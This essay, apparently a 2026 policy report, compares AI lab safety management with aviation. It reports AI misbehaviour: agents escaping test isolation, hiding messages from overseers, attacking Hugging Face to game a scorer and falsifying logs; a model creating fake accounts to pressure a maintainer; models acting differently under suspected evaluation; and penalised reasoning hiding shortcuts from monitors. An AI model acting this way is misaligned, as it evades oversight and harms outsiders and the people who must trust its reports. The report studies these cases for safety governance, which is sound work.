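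All three of the usual reasons for not reporting were present at Boeing. Employees were unsure which reporting system to use, doubted that Speak Up was anonymous, and did not consistently hear what had happened to their reports. A manager who set someone's pay might also have to investigate that person's complaint. Most employees preferred to tell their manager about a problem, but Boeing did not consistently record those conversations in its SMS. A manager might fix a problem locally without the company learning that other teams had it too. Labs could easily make the same mistake if engineers report hazards mainly in chat messages to their team leads.

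The panel also found that Boeing counted how many employees had completed SMS training but did not measure what they could do afterwards. Product safety accounted for about 4% of executives' 2022 annual incentive award. That is a small share for what Boeing called its top priority, although executives could also lose pay for misconduct that compromised safety.

The panel's evidence has limits. It relied mainly on qualitative methods and concentrated on the part of Boeing that approves designs and aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews. But the NTSB later found a similar gap on the 737 production line, where none of 15 workers, managers and contractors could explain what an SMS was. Most thought "safety culture" meant avoiding injuries at work.

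In June 2025 the NTSB concluded that Boeing's voluntary SMS was "an immature program" without formal FAA oversight, and had not identified the risk that led to the accident. None of the FAA inspectors it interviewed had been trained to oversee an SMS. Boeing had not planned to fully integrate the system into production until 2025, so the accident is a poor test of what a mature SMS can do. It is better evidence of how slowly an SMS reaches the factory floor, since it happened more than two years after Boeing put the system into operation and five years after the second crash.

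The NTSB said it could not assess Boeing's safety culture. Most of the production workers it interviewed felt comfortable raising concerns with their managers, though a few feared reprisals. Investigators had planned a wider survey for October 2024, but a seven-week strike began shortly beforehand. By December they thought the answers would no longer reflect the culture when Boeing built the aircraft, so they dropped the survey. The NTSB asked the FAA to convene another independent panel instead.

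In September 2024, the FAA agreed with all 53 of the expert panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone (FAA, *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations*, 2024). In June 2025, the NTSB's chair said that Boeing's new chief executive had made many safety improvements but that more was needed (OPB, 2025).

### What is known about the labs

Nobody appears to have published a safety culture survey of a frontier developer comparable to those done in European aviation. The Future of Life Institute's index has an indicator on reporting culture, but it relies on public material and companies' own answers. These sources reveal most about labs whose employees have complained publicly, and little about labs where everyone stays quiet because they are either content or afraid.

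The European Union's code of practice calls for companies to promote a healthy risk culture. It lists possible signs of one, including anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and internal reporting channels that people use and the company acts on. These are sensible things to measure, but outsiders can't judge the results unless companies publish them.

Public statements by staff give only limited evidence about a lab's safety culture. Jan Leike, who resigned as co-leader of an OpenAI safety team in May 2024, wrote that safety culture had taken a back seat to products. The next month, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to let staff criticise them openly. These people knew the companies from inside, but they were not a random sample of staff, and the labs have changed a great deal since.

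More recent evidence, from the labs' conduct in 2026, is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused valuable work for safety reasons, but some of Anthropic's overloaded reviewers dismissed real problems. None of this shows whether a junior engineer could delay a launch without harming their career.

Investigators have already linked a death to an AI developer's safety culture. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* recounts that the NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. The NTSB also cited Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to address their growing complacency, and attributed all three to an "inadequate safety culture". It could infer the poor culture from what Uber had failed to do, without a survey.

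### Could a lab become a high-reliability organisation?

Some people think AI companies should aim higher than an ordinary SMS and become *high-reliability organisations*. Researchers developed the idea by studying air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and a nuclear aircraft carrier, where serious accidents were rare even though the work was complicated and dangerous. People in such organisations constantly look for signs of failure, resist simple explanations, pay close attention to daily operations, prepare to recover from surprises, and let whoever knows most about a problem decide.

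The 2022 essay *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* gives an example of simplifying a problem too early. NASA staff classed the damage to the space shuttle Columbia as a "tile problem" for maintenance, which made it seem less serious than it was. A lab reviewer who labels an odd alert "false positive" could make a similar mistake.

The essay's main evidence that an organisation can learn these habits comes from hospitals. One report found that after a group of hospitals changed its training and procedures, serious safety events fell to zero over nine years. It defined these events as departures from the standard of care that caused patients more than minor temporary harm. The essay is openly sceptical of the zero, with good reason, because the hospitals relied on staff to report unusual events and on specialists to decide which ones to investigate. A fall in reporting would therefore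 also have reduced the count. Doctors had no formal training in the reporting process, and nurses usually filed reports for them.

The author later used the hospital results to suggest a minimum time for such a change, but doubted that they were strong enough to support one. If a hospital needs most of a decade, a lab should start long before its models become dangerous. Hospital staff also have an advantage over people trying to prevent a disaster that has never happened, because they can see the patients they harm.

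The essay questions whether the model fits research companies at all. A controller who makes a mistake usually finds out quickly, but an AI researcher may not learn for months that a training decision was harmful. Letting the best-informed person decide is also harder when the person who knows most about building an AI model knows little about security. The author thought designing new aircraft or doing dangerous biological research might be closer to AI work. Boeing's record makes the aircraft comparison less reassuring than it may have seemed in 2022.

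Rapid growth makes the problem worse. If a lab doubles its staff in a year and nobody leaves, half its employees have been there less than a year. They learn how things are done from colleagues who may be almost as new. Staff turnover had left Boeing with a less experienced workforce, and when workers opened or closed the door plug, nobody on duty had done either before.

Slow feedback is less of a concern for a lab's daily operations than for its research. Labs run huge numbers of agent tasks and find out fairly quickly when a model escapes from a test environment. They can build reliable habits for permissions, monitoring and handovers, though they can't practise on catastrophes.

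### Does culture reach the AI agents?

AI agents now do much of a lab's work, often in teams. An agent has no career to protect, but it can still treat a problem as somebody else's job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model.

In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were instructed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The agents could not do both, so they had to choose between safety and savings. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each to meet the safety target, which comes to $1,080 per patient before the cost of discharging anyone.

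Each team had a project manager and eight coders, each responsible for one part of the program. In a second task, agents built a news recommender and had to choose between attracting views and avoiding misinformation. The table shows how much worse the teams did on safety than a single agent.

| Model | Sepsis: fewer cases caught | News: more misinformation recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 points | 3 points |
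| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 points | 17 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 points | 12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point | 14 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 points | 15 points |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A lab can't assume that a model will behave well in a team because it behaves well alone, or that a team will do well on the next task because it did well on the last.

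To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts of the sepsis task. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they noticed fewer missed cases, and they were less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted statistically for 84% of the sepsis gap. This doesn't prove that these behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers observed them rather than assigning them. The model also had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its judgements, although it had to support each one with a quotation. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news task.

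Having agents review each other's work did not close the sepsis gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close it either. Naming one coder as safety lead, with permission to change any file, worked better but unevenly. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the project manager. On average across the models, it raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 32 percentage points, compared with 26 for the lead alone and 15 for the specification alone. On the news task, the combination helped by about 9 points and the lead alone by 2.

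The study covered only Anthropic's models, and its tasks forced a conflict that real work may not. Still, a lab can test its agents' culture in a way Boeing could never test its own. Srinivasan and colleagues randomly assigned different arrangements and analysed more than 1,000 runs of the sepsis task. A lab could run the same kind of test on its own coding agents before giving a team of them write access, and repeat it whenever the lab changed the model. It would also have to let the safety lead slow the work down, because catching more cases on the sepsis task generally meant spending more money.

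## How would incidents be investigated, and who would check the system?

Most of what the public knows about Boeing's SMS comes from outsiders who could read its records and question its staff. Airlines face similar checks. Investigators independent of the regulator examine accidents, airlines pool data to find problems too rare for a single airline to notice, and the regulator inspects each company's SMS. AI labs have only some of these checks, and a breach in July 2026 showed how many were missing.

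### How outsiders check an airline

The NTSB investigates American transport accidents but can't write rules or punish anyone. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, suggest that this limit and the board's insulation from politics make companies more willing to cooperate. Companies can also take part in an investigation and see its findings. Federal law keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can use the facts its staff collect.

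A separate investigator can also criticise the regulator, which would be judging itself if it investigated alone. After the Washington collision, the NTSB faulted the FAA for where it had put the helicopter route and for ignoring warnings about the route.

Checking an SMS before an accident is harder than investigating one afterwards, because there is no specific failure to explain. *Aviation Safety Oversight Tools, Technologies, and Techniques* (Gilbert, Lamont and Bell, 2025) surveyed the methods for the FAA. ICAO, the European Union and Britain each have an evaluation tool. The European one grades whether each part of an SMS is present, suitable, operating and effective. The railway in the Lac-Mégantic disaster had a written SMS for eight years before anyone began using it, so an inspector applying this scale would have had to check more than the manual.

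An inspector can also pick a few recent changes and ask how the company assessed them. At a lab, the inspector might read the hazard log's entry on the coding agent's write access, then check on the live system whether the agent can edit its monitor's settings.

Gilbert and colleagues recommend studying the causes of incidents across many companies and combining the results with information on planned changes, so that inspectors can look at the riskiest changes first. They also found a weakness in how regulators judge themselves, because audits of oversight mostly rate how fully a regulator has put its procedures in place. They want research into how well oversight reduces risk. An AI regulator could copy aviation's inspection methods, but nobody has measured their effect well.

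### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated computers and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another in an internal software service, then used it to reach the internet | A team at OpenAI saw signs of both in late May |
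| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Security staff repaired it, which happened to erase the notes, and testing resumed |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board and regained internet access | OpenAI did not realise |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July |
| 13–19 July | Took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters | An alert on 19 July prompted an investigation |
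| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, then told Hugging Face and the public |

On 17 July, OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

The late-May observation was the best chance to prevent all this. The people leading the response in July did not know that the agents had been using the service as a message board, or why that mattered, so they treated the outage as an ordinary security problem and restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several such warning signs, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response. With an SMS, the team in May would have filed a report, and someone would have been responsible for the hazard.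 The July team could then have searched the hazard log before restarting the tests. It might still have misread the entry, since nobody had seen agents organise themselves on this scale.

Three accounts of the breach followed. Hugging Face published the first on 29 July. OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August, after working with the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, published a 91-page analysis that OpenAI had asked for. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that METR and Redwood identified about 1,200 agents that had used the message board. These agents sent 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents joined the attack.

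The investigators learned a good deal about why the agents did it. OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test with 898 tasks, 198 of which its models had never solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. METR and Redwood found that the agents already knew how to produce an answer for any task, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that it would accept their answers as honest. Many people had assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers. OpenAI adds that its version of the scorer did not make the check the agents were worried about, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

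One lesson is that agents need an acceptable way to give up on a task. Another is that tests can be more dangerous than products, because labs often run them with fewer safeguards. According to OpenAI's report, as quoted by CyberScoop, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when they run with the software and instructions used for ChatGPT.

The outside investigators could not examine OpenAI itself in the same way. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that they agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. The period they could study was also limited. Forlini gives it as 7 to 13 July and Mission Local as 26 June to 13 July, and neither range includes May.

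METR and Redwood could read the agents' private reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts, but they couldn't ask what became of the observation in late May. In its report on the Washington collision, the NTSB went back to 2013 to find out who had proposed moving the helicopter route and who had rejected the idea. That kind of finding is more useful to a safety management system because it shows what happens to a warning inside a company. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how the late May observation was handled, but nobody outside the company has to agree with the result.

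State officials have more power to demand answers. California's attorney general opened an investigation, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. But their job is to find out whether the company broke the law, rather than how the next lab can avoid the same failure.

### What the law required

California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director at the office said the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

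The threshold is high because the act lists only a few kinds of incident. They include deaths or injuries caused by a stolen model or by loss of control over one, and harm from a catastrophe the act is meant to prevent. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. This last kind is closest to the Hugging Face case, because the agents worked on falsifying the logs of their own actions. The deputy director gave the office's view 16 days before METR and Redwood published their analysis.

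OpenAI did notify the European Union's authorities. But *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that EU rules do not require an independent investigation or oblige developers to share lessons routinely with the rest of the industry.

The table compares the main duties. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law take effect in January 2027.

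| Rules | Main duty | Near misses | Training, testing and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Not required | Only incidents on the short list, plus regular summaries of risk assessments |
| New York, RAISE Act | Report within 72 hours | Not required | Only incidents that meet the act's definition |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Independent audit every year from 2028 | Not required | Depends on what the auditors examine |
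| European Union, AI Act | Report serious incidents to regulators | Not required | Gaps, according to GovAI |
| US federal practices, October 2026 | Notify the government (voluntary) | Included | Included |

California's summaries are the only regular information about internal deployment that an American state now receives. According to the Cal OES page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summaries are confidential, and they contain the developer's own opinion of its risks. Before July 2026, that opinion might well have left out a message board that senior staff knew nothing about.

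Shorter deadlines will help less than they seem to, because they run only from when a developer learns of an incident. OpenAI announced its role in the attack a day after discovering it, so it would have met even New York's deadline, but the agents had broken in more than a week earlier. The false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for about two months. A lab with poor monitoring can therefore obey a 72-hour rule and still report very late. If the law also required labs to report the date of the incident, regulators could at least see how long each lab took to notice it.

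OpenAI now wants California to strengthen the act. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the proposed definition would cover conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. Because it says "could", the definition might cover some near misses. But it would leave out an escape that threatened only the lab's own systems, which is how this incident began. The Next Web also reported that similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta had not triggered the law.

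### What the federal government added in October

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the US government responded within days of Anthropic disclosing the visa applications and the false police tip. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting, it asked Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, to design a disclosure process. The next day, three agencies published guidance on handling incidents during training and testing.

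NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set, even if no outsider is harmed. A *control near-miss* is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

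These definitions cover far more of what happens day to day in a lab than California's definitions do. The agents' internet access in late May, about six weeks before they reached Hugging Face, would probably have counted as a control incident. The opening example, in which a model used a colleague's password to get to another server, would probably have counted too.

The ten practices follow an incident from preparation through detection, response and recovery to reporting. They call for drills, severity scores, channels for outsiders to report problems, and limits on communication between agents. Developers should expect their agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the setup. After an incident, developers should verify and strengthen containment before letting agents run again. In July, OpenAI removed one escape route and restarted its tests, and the agents were back on the internet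 by the 8th.

All of this is voluntary, and the sharing arrangements are unfinished. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed incident information sharing as an area for future work, along with how to divide responsibilities among developers, deployers and users.

### Learning from a report or punishing someone for it

Reporting systems for learning and for accountability usually need different designs. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe a reporting system in terms of seven design choices. The table applies these to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System and to California's law.

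| Choice | NASA's system | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Evidence for policy, and accountability |
| Who reports to whom | Aviation workers to NASA | Developers and the public to a state office |
| Type of incident | Safety | Safety and security |
| How close to harm | Hazards and near misses | Mostly actual harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Compulsory for developers |
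| Anonymity | NASA learns the name, then removes it | The state knows the company |
| What happens next | Alerts and a public database | A yearly summary without company names, from 2027 |

Wei and Heim found few systems that pursue both goals, because a choice that helps one often harms the other. Companies won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. A government that wants both may therefore need two systems, as aviation has. Wei and Heim also warn that regulators can have a reason to avoid asking for reports, because a long list of incidents makes the regulator look bad. Their study shows what established industries commonly do and why it might work, but it doesn't measure which designs prevented the most harm.

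It therefore matters who receives the reports. Pilots trust NASA partly because it has no power over their licences. Labs have less reason to trust the federal government, which buys their models and whose directive in June led Anthropic to switch off two of its own. An official at the Department of War may be well placed to respond to a dangerous breach but less likely to hear about small ones.

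Liability is a further deterrent. Hoefer points out that a candid report says what failed, who knew and when, which helps other developers and would be equally useful to someone suing the company. GovAI tries to deal with this problem along with the gaps in the law. Its brief recommends that policymakers:

- extend compulsory reporting to near misses;
- cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use;
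- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
- require more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to their source;
- specify which data developers must preserve;
- try out *safe harbours*, which limit the legal consequences of early and candid reports;
- make developers plan their repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

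The Hugging Face case supports most of these. With better tracing, Hugging Face might have known within hours whose agents were in its systems. An independent investigator could have asked about late May. The safe harbour is the hardest to design, because a generous one would let a lab escape the consequences of recklessness by confessing quickly. Aviation protects only some conduct, as with the FAA's waiver for pilots. A lab might likewise get protection for an honest mistake in a test environment, provided it reported the mistake promptly and nobody was hurt.

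Companies could also share lessons without waiting for a law. Simpson and colleagues conclude from the history of aviation and nuclear power that voluntary schemes can be important because they draw on what companies know about their own technology. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear plant operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and share lessons. They had a strong reason to take their own inspectors seriously because a regulator could shut a plant down. AI companies have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but no regulator with similar power oversees them.

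### Can names be removed when there are only a few labs?

There are only a handful of frontier labs, so the details that make an incident report useful often identify the lab. Any summary of July's events that mentioned a hacking test, a message board and a company that hosts AI models would point to OpenAI even without naming it.

Pooled statistics have a similar problem. Suppose three labs each tell a trusted host how many times an agent escaped from its test environment, and the host publishes only the total of 12. A lab that had 2 escapes knows that its two rivals had 10 between them. If one rival drops out, the remaining two labs can each work out the other's figure by subtraction. To prevent this, the pool needs more members or must publish vaguer figures, which would be much less useful.

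The reporting lab's identity matters less if the host describes the hazard and leaves out the details of the incident. An alert could warn that agents may pass messages to one another through any service where they can write files, and recommend checking for this. Every lab could act on the alert without learning who found the problem. The host would have to wait a while before sending it, or rival labs could guess the source from recent news. NASA's alerts to airports already work much like this, since an airport needs to know which sign is confusing but not which pilot misread it.

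Some lessons depend on the details. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot exercise, took another approach, in which one outside group examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report said that, apart from the exceptions it noted, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. The reviewers could compare the companies even where the companies could not see each other's data.

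Removing names will therefore protect a lab's engineers better than the lab itself. To protect the engineers, the host can leave out job titles, dates and the project's name, and tell the lab only what it needs to fix the problem. The lab will often have to accept that others know it was involved, and it will be more willing to do so if the law limits how they can use the information.

### What outside reviewers have achieved

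Labs have begun letting outsiders check their safety claims before an incident occurs. METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports are the best-documented example, and they show what outside reviewers can achieve with access and how much that depends on the terms of access.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February report. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but thought that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show this. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report, so readers could see both what Anthropic had first written and the improved version.

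The next review of this subject concerned whether AI progress had doubled in speed, one of the tests in Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares Anthropic's public August report with the private version METR saw. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

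METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. It also found that those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. Readers of the public report could not have known how close the decision was.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic gave it unusual access for this work, including data on training and computing power and interviews with staff. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could speed up other developers. METR could freely state its main conclusions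 about risk, and could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered.

That right to disclose matters more than it may seem to. In September, METR (2026) had evaluated the model Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, such as scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic also kept a veto over the lighter October review by Jurkovic and colleagues. By November, readers at least knew what kinds of evidence were missing, but they still had to trust METR's judgement of that evidence.

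None of these reviews tests an SMS. METR examined whether Anthropic's conclusions about its models were sound, which is closer to checking a safety case. An inspector of an SMS would ask whether the lab's engineers report near misses, who responds to those reports and whether the fixes last.

### How much should an audit promise?

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose reviews that would cover more of this. Their auditors would look at the whole company, including internal deployment, information security and how it makes decisions about safety. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves:

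| Level | What it involves | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice, relying heavily on what the company provides | Now, for frontier AI in general |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a look at company-wide risks | Soon, for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions still, across the relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
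| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Level 2 is the closest to a regulator's inspection of an SMS. Levels 3 and 4 address the possibility that some of a lab's figures are missing, which METR's reviewers may not notice because they work mainly from what the lab gives them.

Auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and impose a waiting period on people moving between labs and auditing firms. They also want a body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the one that supervises the financial auditors of American public companies. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, so they have experience of the problem but also a stake in the proposal.

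The waiting period would be awkward in a field with so few experts. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, concludes that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI companies. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the state office that receives incident reports. An earlier version of SB 53 could have created demand for auditors by requiring independent audits starting in 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement before the bill became law, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Illinois will now be the first state to require such audits.

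Its audits will be annual, which may be too slow. An auditor who had approved OpenAI's test environments in April 2026 would have finished before the agents left their first note on 12 May. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the assumptions behind it and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. They would also add reviews after a major release or serious incident, and continuous automated checks on anything that changes quickly.

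## Where does the comparison with aviation break down?

More frequent audits would help only if an SMS is the right thing to audit. Stelling and colleagues draw on aviation and nuclear power for their scoring criteria, but they think AI may need a more proactive approach than older industries took. They point out that some harm from AI could be irreversible, that abilities can improve quickly and unpredictably, that advanced models might hide what they can do, and that companies have strong reasons to put speed first. An SMS is already aviation's proactive approach, so it matters which parts of it each of these differences would disable.

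### Catastrophes are too rare to count

Aircraft designers can look up how often pumps and valves have failed. An AI lab has no such record for a model that sabotages its successor or helps someone spread a disease, so it lacks a *base rate*, which is how often an event normally happens.

Testing can't fill the gap. If an event has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. Statisticians therefore use the *rule of three*: after n trials without an event, they can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n. The table applies the rule to the coding agent, which makes 50,000 changes a year.

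| Rate the lab wants to rule out | Event-free changes needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 6 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 600 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 60,000 years |

Even if Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts had found no incidents, it could only have supported an upper limit on the incident rate of about one in 160 million, well short of what is needed. The search did find incidents. For such a limit to hold, the transcripts would also need to come from the same model in similar conditions.

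Aircraft makers estimate the risk of rare failures by measuring how often parts fail and combining the results, rather than by flying three billion test hours. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. A lab could try the same calculation. If an agent attempts something dangerous in one task in 10,000, and a monitor misses one attempt in 100, then a dangerous attempt will succeed in one task in a million. But this assumes the two failures are independent. An agent that made its attempts only when it expected the monitor to miss them could succeed as often as once in 10,000 tasks.

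Supporters of an SMS can reply that an organisation using one learns mainly from precursors, which are much more common than catastrophes. AI now produces plenty of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model acted outside the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

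That is 21% of runs, and the underlying rate is probably between roughly 11% and 35%. So 43 runs were enough to usefully estimate how often a precursor occurs, although the estimate applies only to similar tests. In this one, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models were off.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer into accepting it. Nobody was harmed, and the institute later improved the isolation and monitoring of its tests. UK AISI has also described a model that was given a task made impossible by a misconfiguration. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test infrastructure, and set off a security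 alert. The institute treats its counts of such cheating as minimums because its monitor may miss some cases.

Precursors help only if they resemble the early stages of the harm a lab wants to prevent. Thomas's review found little evidence that ordinary injuries predict industrial disasters. An agent that attacks outsiders to finish a test has already taken some of the steps involved in a serious loss of control, so a lab should count such cases. Someone who uses a model to design a pathogen might leave no comparable series of small failures.

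Without base rates, therefore, a lab cannot credibly claim to have measured the risk of catastrophe and found it acceptably low. Their absence matters much less for the rest of the SMS. The once-in-a-billion standard comes from certification, and a lab can report hazards, restrict permissions and check its controls without knowing the probability of a disaster.

### Some harm is irreversible

If a hidden fault would cause ten crashes over the life of an aircraft fleet, investigators who find it after the first crash can prevent the other nine. But finding the cause afterwards may prevent nothing if the first event is an engineered pandemic, or a model that its developers can't bring back under control.

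An SMS partly addresses this problem, because it is meant to find hazards before anyone gets hurt. But companies and regulators have often needed an accident before they acted on what they knew. The FAA removed the dangerous part of the Washington helicopter route only after 67 people had died, and Boeing was still assessing its process for removing parts when the door plug blew out. Both organisations had the warnings they needed but didn't treat them as urgent. A lab can't rely on a survivable disaster to make it act.

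Past accidents also help aviation analysts recognise which near misses matter. When two aircraft pass too close together, an analyst knows they could have collided. An AI analyst who reads that agents have been leaving notes for one another has to work out where that might lead, with no past catastrophe for comparison. In May 2026, people at OpenAI saw agents doing this and didn't grasp its importance.

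Some harm can't be reversed, which is a good reason not to rely on an SMS alone for the gravest risks. A lab also needs limits, such as capability thresholds, that it sets in advance and obeys without waiting for an accident. An SMS can support those limits by checking that the lab runs the tests and acts on the results. A lab can learn from failures it can recover from, such as a ruined training run, much as an airline does.

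### The hazard can respond to measurement

Unlike a cracked bolt on an aircraft, which stays cracked during an inspection, a model may act differently when it suspects a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

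Clean tests could be much less reassuring if the agent suspects it is being tested. The coding agent's 1,000 clean tests put its rate of bad behaviour below 0.3%. If the agent suspected a test in 960 of them, and the lab counted only the other 40, that upper limit would rise to 7.5%, assuming those 40 were otherwise typical.

Discounting all the other tests may be too harsh, because a model can suspect it is being tested and still behave the same way. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure that comes closer to what a lab needs to know. Anthropic examined its models' internal activity in automated audits and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. As cheema complains, Anthropic gave little idea of how much the models' behaviour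 changed, or in which direction.

A model might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the UK AISI incident in simulations and found many cases of the second. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

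Training can spoil a measurement too. Many labs monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to this written reasoning during a small training run that was not part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| Measure | Change during training |
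|---|---|
| Use of words about taking shortcuts | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
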